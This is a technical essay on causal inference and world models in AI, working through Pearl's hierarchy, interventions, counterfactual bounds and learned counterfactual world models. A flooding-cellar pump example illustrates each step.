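All of this is compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which learners that need to predict the same things will keep the same information. But they may still store it in different variables. Kori and Russo explain that data often determine a model's variables only up to certain transformations, such as swapping, rescaling or mixing them. For example, a learner could store the total amount of water in rooms A and B and the difference between the two amounts, instead of the amount in each room. It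 would have the same information and could make the same predictions, but raising its "total" by 20 litres while leaving the difference alone would add 10 litres to each room. Someone who assumed that its variables stood for the rooms would misread it. So it is reasonable to expect some familiar concepts in a system whose tasks resemble ours, but not to rely on this to make its world model readable.

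### The domino computer

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a model that tracks every state correctly may not amount to understanding. One of their examples is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter about a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can travel along chains, split, join and loop. To find out whether 641 is prime, the operator puts 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The machine then tests possible divisors. A chain called the divisor stretch falls if it finds one, and another chain falls if it doesn't.

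Suppose someone asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never fell. A model that tracks dominoes can correctly trace this to the domino's neighbours not falling, nor their neighbours, and so on. But the explanation people want is that 641 is prime, and no description of standing and fallen dominoes includes that fact.

A model of every domino could predict each fall and the effect of removing any piece, but it would not give an explanation that a person could use.

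An obvious response is to add a variable for whether the number in the input row is prime. This variable meets both requirements for a good abstraction. It predicts whether the divisor stretch will fall, and changing the input from 641 to any composite number, such as 640 or 642, makes the stretch fall. It does not determine when the stretch falls, because the machine may find some divisors sooner than others. It also works only while the machine is intact. If the stretch stays up with 640 dominoes in the input row, a spring may have jammed, and a repairer will need the detailed model to find it.

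Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this response and object that if a state can include any abstraction, no failure could count against the idea that world models explain understanding. Defenders would be putting the understanding into the states and then claiming to have found it there.

The condition for causal abstraction partly answers this objection, because a proposed variable can fail it. "The number is odd" fails because 9 dominoes make the divisor stretch fall and 11 don't. But the condition only checks variables that someone has proposed. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for choosing among the abstractions that pass.

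A variable can also give the right answer without explaining anything. A model could store a list of every number up to 1,000 that makes the divisor stretch fall. It would have the right yes-or-no answer for 641, but it could not explain why 641 is missing from the list or predict what 1,009 dominoes would do. To do either, it would also need to represent what a divisor is and which loops test for one. Richer variables can supply the explanation, but only if the model also represents how they relate to one another and to the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi are right that a world model, even a perfectly accurate one, is not enough for understanding.

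Their other examples are harder to address by adding variables. A reader can check every step of a mathematical proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Niels Bohr's theory that electrons jump between fixed orbits seems arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know that he was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. In both cases, the reader doesn't know the purpose of the person who devised the proof or theory. The householder would need to know the installer's purpose to understand why the alarm's mark is where it is, but not to work out why the alarm sounded.

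## What does reasoning about interventions add to prediction?

Suppose the householder has settled on three variables for each night: whether it rained, whether the pump ran and whether the cellar flooded. Her log shows that the cellar flooded on 24 per cent of the nights when the pump ran and on 24 per cent of the nights when it didn't, so knowing only whether the pump ran doesn't help her predict a flood. But the cellar would flood three times as often with the pump always off as with it always on, so she would be wrong to conclude from her log that the pump is useless and to sell it.

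### The pump in numbers

It rains on half of all nights. The rain sensor is unreliable and runs the pump on 80 per cent of rainy nights and 20 per cent of dry ones. The probability of a flood depends on both the weather and the pump:

| | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dry | 0 | 0.1 |

The pump makes a flood less likely in either kind of weather. (Groundwater explains the floods on dry nights.) In 1,000 typical nights, the log would look like this:

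| Weather | Pump | Nights | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | On | 400 | 120 |
| Rain | Off | 100 | 80 |
| Dry | On | 100 | 0 |
| Dry | Off | 400 | 40 |

The pump ran on 500 nights, and 120 of them had floods. It stayed off on the other 500, and 120 of those had floods too. In probabilities:

P(flood | on) = P(rain | on) × 0.3 + P(dry | on) × 0 = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24

P(flood | off) = P(rain | off) × 0.8 + P(dry | off) × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

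The pump looks useless because it mostly runs on the nights when a flood is most likely. If the householder overrides the sensor and runs the pump every night, it will still rain on only half of them:

P(flood | do(on)) = P(rain) × 0.3 + P(dry) × 0 = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15

P(flood | do(off)) = P(rain) × 0.8 + P(dry) × 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Both pairs of calculations use the same flood probabilities and differ only in the weight given to rain, because switching the pump on by hand provides no evidence about the weather.

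### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which. The cellar's graph has three arrows: rain → pump, rain → flood and pump → flood. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. For example, there is no arrow from the pump to the rain because running the pump doesn't change the weather. Rain is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the pump and the flood and so creates an association between them that doesn't come from the pump's effect on the flood.

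The graph lets us write the probability of any combination of rain (r), pump (p) and flood (f) as a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(r, p, f) = P(r) × P(p | r) × P(f | r, p)

The middle factor describes the sensor. The expression do(p) means that someone sets the pump from outside, so the sensor no longer has any say. We therefore delete its factor and leave the others alone:

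P(r, f | do(p)) = P(r) × P(f | r, p)

Adding up the rainy and dry cases gives the 0.15 and 0.45 above. The general rule, called the truncated factorisation, is that the probability of an outcome after an intervention is the product of P(v | pa(v)) over every variable v that the intervention didn't set, where pa(v) stands for the direct causes of v. The rule works only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables and the intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For instance, it would fail if running the pump all night burned out its motor.

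The numbers in the log can't tell us which graph is right. Suppose that the log's weather column instead recorded whether the garden was waterlogged, with exactly the same figures. The pump empties into the garden, and some of the water seeps back into the cellar. The arrow now runs from the pump to the garden, so the factor to delete is P(p), and the formula becomes

P(flood | do(on)) = P(waterlogged | on) × 0.3 + P(not waterlogged | on) × 0 = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24

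The same calculation gives 0.24 with the pump off, so here the pump really is useless. We use the first calculation for rain because we know that pumps don't cause rain, which we can't learn from the table.

Observation and intervention can even give opposite answers about whether a treatment works. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The results differ because doctors usually prescribe the drug for a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps these people, who make up a quarter of the population, and harms everyone else.

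An analyst could get the right answer without measuring resistance. Resistance affects who receives the drug only through the symptom, so the analyst can compare patients with the same symptom and then weight the results by how common the symptom is. This is called back-door adjustment, and we also used it with the rain.

### What observations cannot settle

Bareinboim and colleagues show that the problem is general by proving the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem applies to structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved disturbance. Roughly, for a model chosen at random, there is zero probability that complete information at one level of Pearl's hierarchy answers every question at the level above.

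Observations are never enough to answer every question about interventions unless we add assumptions, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). The usual summary is that the levels almost never collapse into one another, but the "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals. The proof for interventions shows how to build a rival to any model that matches its observations but disagrees about the effect of some intervention. If the variables in the original depend on one another, the rival has a single hidden variable that drives all of them, so that none affects any other. If they don't, the rival adds an influence that doesn't change the observations.

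If the cellar's log omits the weather, it fits a world in which the pump does nothing and the cellar floods on 24 per cent of nights whether or not the pump runs. It also fits the real cellar, where the pump prevents many floods but runs mostly when it rains. A million more nights of data would not help to distinguish the two.

No method can answer every question about interventions correctly from observations alone, without causal assumptions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of models in which a short, fixed description is enough to answer every observational question, while the information needed for interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables. These are worst cases, and ordinary systems may be easier.

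Despite the theorem, observations can still narrow down an answer. In the log that omits the weather, the pump ran and the cellar flooded on 12 per cent of all nights. The pump was off on half of all nights, and if it had run on those too, the cellar might have flooded on none of them, all of them or any number in between. So P(flood | do(on)) must be between 0.12 and 0.62. That range is too wide to be much use to the householder, since it contains both 0.15 and 0.45, but it can't be narrowed without more information. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and the same observations in which an action succeeds with probability 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other, the two ends of the corresponding range.

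With causal assumptions, we can sometimes predict the effects of interventions from observations alone. If we know the causal graph and have measured all the common causes, we can calculate the effect of any intervention on the variables in the graph. If some common causes are unmeasured, we can use a set of three rules called the do-calculus to determine which effects we can still calculate.

We may not even need to know the graph in advance. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) uses the correlation between storks and human births in European countries as an example. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and data on the two variables alone fit all three explanations. But if we assume that one variable is a function of the other plus independent noise, the model usually fits in only one direction, although there are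 exceptions, such as a linear relationship with normally distributed noise. According to Schölkopf, several methods can now detect the direction of causation better than chance. They still require assumptions about the general form of the relationship, but not prior knowledge of which variable causes the other.

### Pearl's argument about human-level AI

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, used the hierarchy to argue that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence by learning from data alone. He wrote that most learning systems adjust their parameters to fit observations, which keeps them at the level of association even with a better objective function or a larger dataset. They can't predict what would happen if we doubled a price or banned cigarettes unless something similar has happened before. People can answer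 such questions because they have a mental model of their surroundings that they can alter in imagination. Pearl credits this ability with letting humans develop eyeglasses and telescopes in little more than a thousand years, while eagles took millions of years to evolve their eyesight. He concluded that learning machines need causal models too.

This argument's appeal to the hierarchy is sound, but it is about what information a system has. It doesn't show that engineers must build in a causal model, because data that include interventions might supply the missing information. The historical part is weaker because, even if causal models explain human progress, other kinds of system might reach the same level in another way.

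Pearl accepts that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning at the second level. If the householder tosses a coin each night to decide whether to run the pump, rain no longer affects whether it runs, and she can learn the pump's effect directly from her results, without a causal graph or a record of the weather.

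This reply only covers interventions that someone has tried, which is why Pearl's examples involve ones that nobody has. The householder can learn from the coin tosses what the pump does, but not what would happen if she sealed the floor. To predict that without trying it, she needs to know how much of the water comes up through the floor and that sealing it won't affect the rain or the sensor. A causal model lets her combine what she knows about these separate mechanisms, which an agent that has only learned the results of its own actions can't do.

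### Learning from other people's experiments

Language models get most of their training from text, without acting on anything, but this need not confine them to the level of association, because text can include the results of interventions. Scientific papers report experiments, and programmers describe what happened when they changed a line of code. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone else reads about them.

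Such a model might only repeat the causal facts it has read, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn from records of experiments how to investigate something new. They used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed between episodes. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded the effects, then used the results to make a particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate recordings of this expert. The network took no actions of its own during training.

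In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the network had to maximize E in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the link, and earned close to the highest possible reward. A simpler strategy, repeating whichever action had produced the highest E, might also have done quite well. But the network's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched this strategy or any of three others, two of which used only correlations.

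In a harder version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five were relevant. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had not appeared in training.

Explanations also helped in a separate task, in which the network had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. In training, the right object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the network couldn't tell from the examples alone which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape in tests where the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

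Lampinen and colleagues gave a related task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After four worked examples in which two of the features mattered, the model could experiment and find the answer when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the first two features, so the result shows only what the model could do with good prompting.

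These results refute the idea that a passively trained system can't get beyond association. They don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings were full of interventions and the systems could make more during the test. The networks learned a way to find out causes, but they could use it only when they were allowed to act. The worlds were also tiny, and the network had one input and one action for each variable. A system in a real cellar won't be given a list of the variables. Lampinen and colleagues themselves expect active training to produce more reliable strategies.

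### World models trained on logged actions

The expert in these experiments had no private information about the world it was exploring, but people whose actions end up in training data often have some. The householder might look out of the window before deciding whether to switch on the pump, while the log records only her decision and the water. Lampinen and colleagues quote a discussion of this problem by Ortega and colleagues, who warn that imitating an expert's demonstrations is not, in general, enough to train an agent that adapts well when it acts for itself.

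The same problem affects a transition function learned from a log, which gives the effects of actions only if nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the outcome. Kori and Russo list two further conditions:

- **Positivity.** The data include every relevant action in every relevant state. If the sensor had never failed on a rainy night, the log would not show what happens when it rains and the pump is off.
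- **Consistency.** The action in the log is the same as the one under consideration. Results from a pump on mains power may not apply to one running on a weak battery.

An agent that collects its own data can often avoid unmeasured confounding, even if it doesn't act at random. If it chooses actions using only the information its world model also receives, perhaps with some randomness, nothing hidden can influence the choice. Confounding can return if part of the agent uses information the model never sees. For example, a robot might have a reflex that stops its wheels when a bumper touches something. If the log leaves out the bumper readings, a model trained on it may wrongly learn that stopping makes obstacles appear.

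A model trained on logs of human behaviour can mislead a planner. For example, a driver may brake because she has noticed a child whom the car's camera can't see. A model trained on the video and pedal data could learn that a child is more likely to run into the road after a driver brakes. This is a correct forecast about human drivers, but a planner that used it to choose actions might avoid braking, as if braking caused children to run out.

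In the cellar example, a world model trained on the log without the weather would predict a 24 per cent chance of a flood whether the pump was on or off. Its forecasts would be right on average as long as the sensor controlled the pump. But a planner that used the model to save electricity would always leave the pump off, which would raise the flood rate from 24 to 45 per cent.

Training a larger model on the same log would not help, but recording the weather would. If it is too late for that, the householder can still toss a coin each night to decide whether to run the pump. Over 100 nights, she should expect seven or eight floods on the 50 or so nights with the pump on, and 22 or 23 on the nights with it off.

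## What do counterfactuals add, and can they be learned from data?

After 100 nights of coin tosses, the householder will have a fair idea of how much the pump helps on average. But suppose the cellar flooded last night, when it rained and the pump was off. She can't work out from the coin tosses whether it would have flooded even with the pump on.

"What will happen if the pump runs?" and "Would last night's flood have happened if the pump had run?" can have different answers. On rainy nights with the pump on, the cellar floods only 30 per cent of the time, so the owner can expect to avoid a flood tonight by switching it on. But last night's rain may have been too heavy for the pump, so running it might not have prevented that flood.

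AI researchers don't always separate counterfactual questions from questions about interventions. *World Models* describes driving systems that simulate "counterfactual futures" before committing to a route. In Pearl's terms, these are questions about interventions, because the car hasn't taken any of the routes yet. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, comes closer to Pearl's sense of the word by saying that counterfactual models compare alternative actions in the same factual situation. For a true counterfactual, that situation has to include the disturbances that nobody observed.

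### Infer, change, predict

With a structural causal model, anyone can answer a counterfactual question in three steps. Suppose that on rainy nights, somewhere between 10 and 60 centimetres of water would collect in the cellar without the pump, and that every amount in between is equally likely. The pump lowers the peak by 25 centimetres, and we count a flood whenever the water reaches 20 centimetres:

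peak level = inflow − 25 × pump

Here "pump" is 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off, and a result below zero means a dry floor. With these numbers, the flood rates for rainy nights are the same as before, 0.3 with the pump on and 0.8 with it off. Last night the pump was off and the water peaked at 50 centimetres.

1. Infer the disturbance. The pump was off, so the inflow must have been 50 centimetres.
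2. Change the action. Set the pump to 1 and keep the inflow at 50.
3. Predict the outcome. The water would have peaked at 50 − 25 = 25 centimetres, so the cellar would have flooded anyway.

Researchers call these steps abduction, action and prediction. The first step doesn't apply to a question about tonight, because nothing has happened yet from which to infer the inflow. The answer is therefore an average over every possible inflow, which is 0.3.

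Often the evidence only narrows down the disturbance. If the log records that the cellar flooded but not how deep the water was, the inflow could have been anything from 20 to 60 centimetres. The pump would have failed to prevent a flood if the inflow was 45 centimetres or more, which covers 15 of the 40 centimetres in that range. If all inflows in the range are equally likely, the probability that the cellar would have flooded anyway is 15/40, or 0.375.

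### How far two flood rates can take us

The householder probably doesn't have an equation for her cellar. If she has only the two flood rates, she can't calculate a single answer, because different mixtures of nights produce the same rates. Here are two ways in which 100 rainy nights could divide up:

| Kind of rainy night | The pump never causes a flood | The pump sometimes causes a flood |
|---|---|---|
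| Floods with the pump on or off | 30 | 10 |
| Floods only with the pump off | 50 | 70 |
| Floods only with the pump on | 0 | 20 |
| Doesn't flood either way | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, the cellar floods on 80 nights with the pump off and on 30 with it on. Of the 80 nights that flood with the pump off, 30 would also have flooded with it on in the first column, but only 10 in the second. The probability that last night's flood would have happened even with the pump on is therefore 30/80 = 0.375 in the first column and 10/80 = 0.125 in the second.

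No other mixture gives a more extreme answer. At most 30 nights can flood either way, because only 30 flood with the pump on. At least 10 must do so, because 80 and 30 add up to 110 and there are only 100 nights. In symbols, for flood rates p_on and p_off,

max(0, p_on + p_off − 1) / p_off ≤ P(would have flooded anyway) ≤ min(p_on, p_off) / p_off

If the pump never causes a flood, the answer is exactly 0.375. That assumption is reasonable for most pumps, but a pump could cause a flood by forcing water back through a cracked pipe, and the flood rates can't rule this out.

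These results come from work on the "probabilities of causation". One of these, the probability of necessity, is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause. For last night's flood and the idle pump, it is between 0.625 and 0.875. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives the tightest possible bounds on such quantities and shows when assumptions like "the pump never causes a flood" reduce them to a single number. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the approach to variables with more than two values, such as a pump with several speeds.

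Tian and Pearl's bounds can also combine experiments with ordinary records. Suppose an old log entry shows that the cellar flooded with the pump off, but not whether it rained. The householder estimates from her coin tosses that the cellar would flood on 15 per cent of all nights if the pump always ran. In the log, the pump ran and the cellar flooded on 12 per cent of nights. The other 3 per cent must be nights when the sensor left the pump off but the cellar would have flooded with it on. The cellar flooded with the pump off on another 12 per cent of nights, so at most a quarter of those floods would have happened with the pump on.

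Extra information can narrow the range further. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) does this by calculating bounds separately for different groups of cases. Suppose the rest of the householder's log records the weather, and two thirds of the floods with the pump off came on rainy nights. For those nights, the range is 0.125 to 0.375. The other floods came on dry nights, when the cellar never floods with the pump on, so both ends of the range are 0. Averaging the two groups, weighted by their share of the floods, raises the lower end of the overall range from 0 to about 0.08 and leaves the upper end at 0.25.

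### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Pearl's hierarchy has the same kind of gap between interventions and counterfactuals as between observations and interventions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this with a very simple example. Let U be a hidden disturbance that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Under action a, the outcome is

Y(a) = U

Under another action a′, the outcome is one of these:

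Y(a′) = U  or  Y(a′) = 1 − U

In both worlds, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an experimenter could try both actions a billion times and still not be able to tell the worlds apart. But if action a has just produced 0.9, then a′ would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. The guess for a′ that minimizes the worst possible squared error is 0.5, which is also the best guess without seeing the outcome of a.

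The cellar example also has a backwards version, in which the peak level with the pump on is 45 − inflow instead of inflow − 25. Both formulas spread the peak evenly over the same range and give a flood rate of 0.3. But for last night's inflow of 50 centimetres, the original formula gives a flood of 25 centimetres and the backwards one gives a dry floor. The backwards formula also makes the probability that a flood would have happened anyway exactly 0.125, the bottom of its range. It implies that the pump works best on the wettest nights, which the householder rejects because of what she knows about pumps. Her records of the pump and the water fit both formulas equally well.

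A better generative model would not help. Such a model turns random noise into realistic outcomes, and it could attempt the three steps by inferring the noise behind what happened and reusing it with a different action. But the same noise need not stand for the same disturbance under every action. Someone could reverse the noise for a single action, swapping high values for low ones, without changing how often the model generates any outcome. The altered model would fit the training data just as well but give different counterfactuals.

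### Reusing the surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* avoids the problem by making an assumption about physics. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts a compact representation of the next camera image instead of the image itself. The main example is a boat in a hidden current. Given where the boat ended up on one heading, the system has to infer where it would have ended up on another.

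An ordinary world model predicts the average result over all the currents the boat might meet. The corrected prediction is

ẑ(a′) = z_next + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

where z represents the situation before the action, z_next what happened after it, a the action taken, a′ the alternative, and μ the model's ordinary prediction. The difference z_next − μ(z, a) is the surprise, or the part of the outcome that the model failed to predict. The formula adds it to the prediction for the alternative action. In the cellar, the average inflow on a rainy night is 35 centimetres, so the model predicts a peak of 35 with the pump off and 10 with it on. Last night's peak was 50, so the corrected prediction is 50 + 10 − 35 = 25 centimetres, the same as the three steps gave.

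The correction needs no further training and no examples of what would have happened otherwise. Control engineers have long reused errors in a similar way, and *Counterfactual World Models* adds an analysis of when this works for learned world models.

The formula is exact if the disturbance changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the action. For example, a uniform current carries the boat equally far on every heading. More generally, the action and the disturbance must act as separate forces. Each then affects the other only by moving the boat to a slightly different place, which matters little over a short time. The squared error, relative to the variation caused by the disturbance, then shrinks roughly with the square of the time step, so halving a short step cuts it to about a quarter. No method using the same information can guarantee a faster rate for every system of this kind.

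The assumption fails if a worn motor delivers only part of the commanded power. The shortfall grows with the command, so the prediction error after a small command is a poor guide to what a large one would have done.

The researchers tested the correction in simulators, which can replay an event with the same disturbance but a different action. They trained each model on about 8,000 short episodes of camera images, in which a new hidden disturbance, such as a miscalibrated joint, affected each action. They compared the models' predictions with the replays. The scores below are R² values for one image encoder, the network that turns images into representations. R² is the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain.

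| Simulated task | Ordinary prediction | Best prediction without seeing the outcome | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38% | 49% | 86% |
| Ball in a cup | 42% | 51% | 94% |
| Robot arm | 45% | 50% | 96% |
| Carrying a glass of water | 42% | 51% | 95% |
| Underwater vehicle | 31% | 52% | 74% |
| Underwater vehicle, 16 times the data | 47% | 52% | 94% |

Across the three encoders in the main comparison, the correction raised scores on the first four tasks from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. The middle column comes from the simulator, which was given every detail of the starting situation but not the disturbance that occurred. A model can therefore gain more from seeing one outcome than from knowing the physics perfectly. When the researchers substituted the outcome of a different disturbance, scores fell to between −15 and 6 per cent, so the correction was using information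 about the particular event.

The size of the gain partly reflects the researchers' choice to tune the disturbances to account for about half the variation. Weaker disturbances would have left less to correct. The corrected scores also depended on a second network, trained with the true values, that converts representations into physical quantities such as joint angles. Without that network, the correction gave 73–94 per cent on the first four tasks.

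Another test measured hindsight planning, which means finding the command that would have reached a goal in the event that just occurred. Planners using the same models succeeded in 35–69 per cent of events with the correction and 9–25 per cent without it. A planner with the exact simulator but no information about the outcome succeeded in 14–23 per cent, while one with both the simulator and the true disturbance always succeeded. With two more attempts at the same event, the corrected planners succeeded in 51–97 per cent.

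### Where the correction fails

The correction can do worse than ignoring the outcome. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Case | Corrected | Ignoring the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty motor that scales the command | −13 to −12% | 41 to 42% |
| The motion of a block that the robot may or may not touch | −44 to 6% | 20 to 39% |
| The cosine of the underwater vehicle's pitch | −38% | 17% |

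The block is hard to predict because a small disturbance can decide whether the robot touches it. If the robot missed the block, the surprise doesn't reveal how hard the robot would have hit it. The cosine of the vehicle's tilt angle fails because it is the same whether the vehicle tips up or down, while the sine works perfectly. More training would not fix either case, because these scores already use exact averages from the simulator. The correction also fails on raw pixels, where it leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving the boat.

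Ordinary data can't show that the correction is safe to use. Outcomes that vary more under large commands than under small ones suggest a fault like the worn motor's. But the worlds with U and 1 − U show no such sign, and if the 1 − U world is the true one, the correction does worse than ignoring the outcome. To rule this out, an engineer needs to know how the disturbance enters the system, have a simulator, or try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

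The correction also needs data without unmeasured confounding, so the researchers chose the tested actions at random. All the tests were in simulation, and each correction covered only one step. The tests show that a system can get accurate counterfactuals from ordinary data and a correct assumption about the physics, and that a wrong assumption can make its answers worse than having no answers.

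### Reporting a range

Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, argues that when the data leave a counterfactual open, a world model should instead report every answer that fits them. In one example, a randomised trial shows that 50 per cent of people recover without a treatment and 70 per cent with it. For someone who took the treatment and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it is 0.286 if the treatment never prevents a recovery, and 0.5 if recovery with the treatment and recovery without it are independent. Rovai gave Claude the full results five times, and it answered 0.40 each time.

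Independence gives 0.5, not 0.40 as Rovai mistakenly says. Rovai's formula gives a full range of 0.286 to 0.714, so Claude's answer was possible, but nothing in the data supported it over any other value in that range.

A larger test used 300 randomly generated causal models. A language model's answers were off by 0.23 on average, and 28 per cent of them were impossible, meaning that no causal model that fits the data could produce them. A simple method that assumes independence gave only possible answers but was still off by 0.18 on average. Rovai's ranges contained the truth every time. This suggests the software works but is little evidence about the world, because each range contains every value that fits the data.

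A range can also include both positive and negative effects, in which case the data don't settle whether something helps or harms. Suppose again that some of the pumped water seeps back from the garden. To isolate the pump's direct effect, we could ask how much it would help if the garden stayed as wet as it would have been with the pump off. Rovai worked through a question of this form in which the direct effect could be anywhere from −0.381 to 0.187, even with the results of every possible experiment. In 300 further models, assuming independence gave the wrong sign 27 per cent of the time.

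Exact ranges quickly become hard to compute as the number of alternative treatments grows. With 40 treatments, the exact calculation involves about 1.1 trillion variables, while the approximation in *WorldKernel* uses 820. The approximate ranges never leave out a possible value, but they can be too wide, as they were in 24 per cent of random cases when the question was about three alternatives at once. Rovai does not claim to have invented a new way of calculating bounds.

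Ranges are safer than single answers but often less useful. Without an assumption about how the current acts, the range for the boat would include every place a current could have carried it on the other heading. The JEPA correction gives a precise position, but its output doesn't show when its assumption is false. Assumptions can also narrow a range. In *WorldKernel*, adding logical rules about some outcomes narrowed the ranges for questions involving other outcomes by an average of 32 per cent. If a system reported both the range and the assumptions behind it, its user could decide whether to accept those assumptions.

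### Credit, blame and debugging

People use counterfactuals mostly to look back. An engineer whose drone missed its landing pad in a gust can ask whether any available command would have worked in that same gust. If none would have, a better planner would not have helped, and the drone may need stronger motors.

Even if another command would have worked, the drone may have made a sensible decision that turned out badly because of an unforeseeable disturbance. To judge the decision, the engineer has to compare what each command could have been expected to achieve beforehand, which is a question about interventions. The counterfactual shows how much of the result was due to the command and how much to the gust.

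Learning systems have a similar problem when they assign credit to their actions. Suppose a robot's weak grip succeeds because a bump happened to push the cup into its hand. A system that credits the grip will wrongly learn that a weak grip works. If the system can work out that most other grips would also have succeeded after that bump, it can give the weak grip less credit.

Courts ask counterfactual questions to decide who is to blame. Under a common standard, described in Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999), a defendant is liable if their action more probably than not caused the damage. Suppose an electrician wrongly left the pump off on the night of the flood. The probability that the cellar would have stayed below the mark with the pump on is between 0.625 and 0.875. The whole range is above one half, so the court could rule against the electrician without a more precise figure.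 Rovai's range of 0.286 to 0.714 includes one half, so the court could not decide from it without a further assumption.

### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) considers counterfactual arguments unnecessary and potentially misleading for working out the likely effects of an action we might take. He points out that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can test assumptions about it, even though the conclusions may depend on them.

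The table of 100 rainy nights supports him. Running the pump cuts the number of floods from 80 to 30 in both columns, so the householder should run it tonight whichever column is right. More than twenty years later, in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022), Dawid was still defending an approach based on decisions, which he said he had pursued "pretty much single-handedly".

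Pearl (2000) replied that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical meaning as any scientific law. His account starts from real background conditions, such as the inflow to the cellar, and derives what would happen under each action. If the householder installed meters for the rain and groundwater, she could check whether the peak with the pump on was inflow − 25 or 45 − inflow. The second, backwards formula would fail on the first very wet night. She could also switch the pump on and off during an hour of steady rain. Counterfactuals are testable when someone can measure the disturbance or hold it steady. Dawid's point still applies when nobody can do either, as with last night's groundwater.

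When a disturbance lasts, the apparent benefit of counterfactuals for decisions can be explained as ordinary prediction. In *Counterfactual World Models*, planners that reused the surprise from one step in the next raised their success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent when the same fault persisted. When each step had a new disturbance, success changed by between −4 and 6 percentage points, and with no disturbance it fell by 4–15 points. Dawid could accept these results, because the last outcome is evidence about a fault that is still there, and using that evidence to choose the next action requires only prediction. *WhatIf* treats as an open question whether explicit causal mechanisms help robots make better decisions than equally flexible predictive models do.

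Some decisions depend on more than the number of floods. In the first column of the table, the pump prevents 50 floods and causes none. In the second, it prevents 70 and causes 20. A householder who only wants fewer floods can ignore the difference, because there are 50 fewer either way. But a manufacturer that has to pay for every flood its pump causes would have to decide whether to sell it without knowing which column is right, because nobody can tell from the flood rates alone.

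Dawid's argument is about choosing actions, so it doesn't address questions of blame. The electrician's case is about a flood that has already happened, so forecasts of future floods can't settle it.

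## Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

Dawid thinks we can choose actions well without counterfactuals. Rodney Brooks considered the world its own best model, and in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) he wanted to do without explicit models altogether. Richens and colleagues accept that later work has largely supported him, since engineers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model.

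The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than people often think, according to Richens and colleagues. People often take it to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, which would seem to refute Brooks. Richens and colleagues say it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. The theorem counts this policy as a model, even if the policy is to do the same thing in *every* state. For example, if a cellar is most predictable when its pump never stops, then a pump that always runs is a good regulator and counts as a "model" of the cellar.

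### What one good policy reveals

Someone who knows that the permanently running pump is the best possible controller can still learn something about its environment from it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much. They consider an observer who initially treats every possible transition function for an environment with n states and m actions as equally likely. Learning which policy earns the most reward there gives the observer n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

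For example, suppose the water in the cellar is low, medium or high, and the pump is on or off. There are 2³ = 8 policies. If the best policy in some environment is to run the pump at every level, then swapping the effects of "on" and "off" when the water is high gives an environment where the best policy is to run it only at the two lower levels. Because of this symmetry, each of the eight policies is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out seven eighths of the environments, which is three bits of information. The result holds for any reward that differs between states and for several ways of adding up rewards over time.

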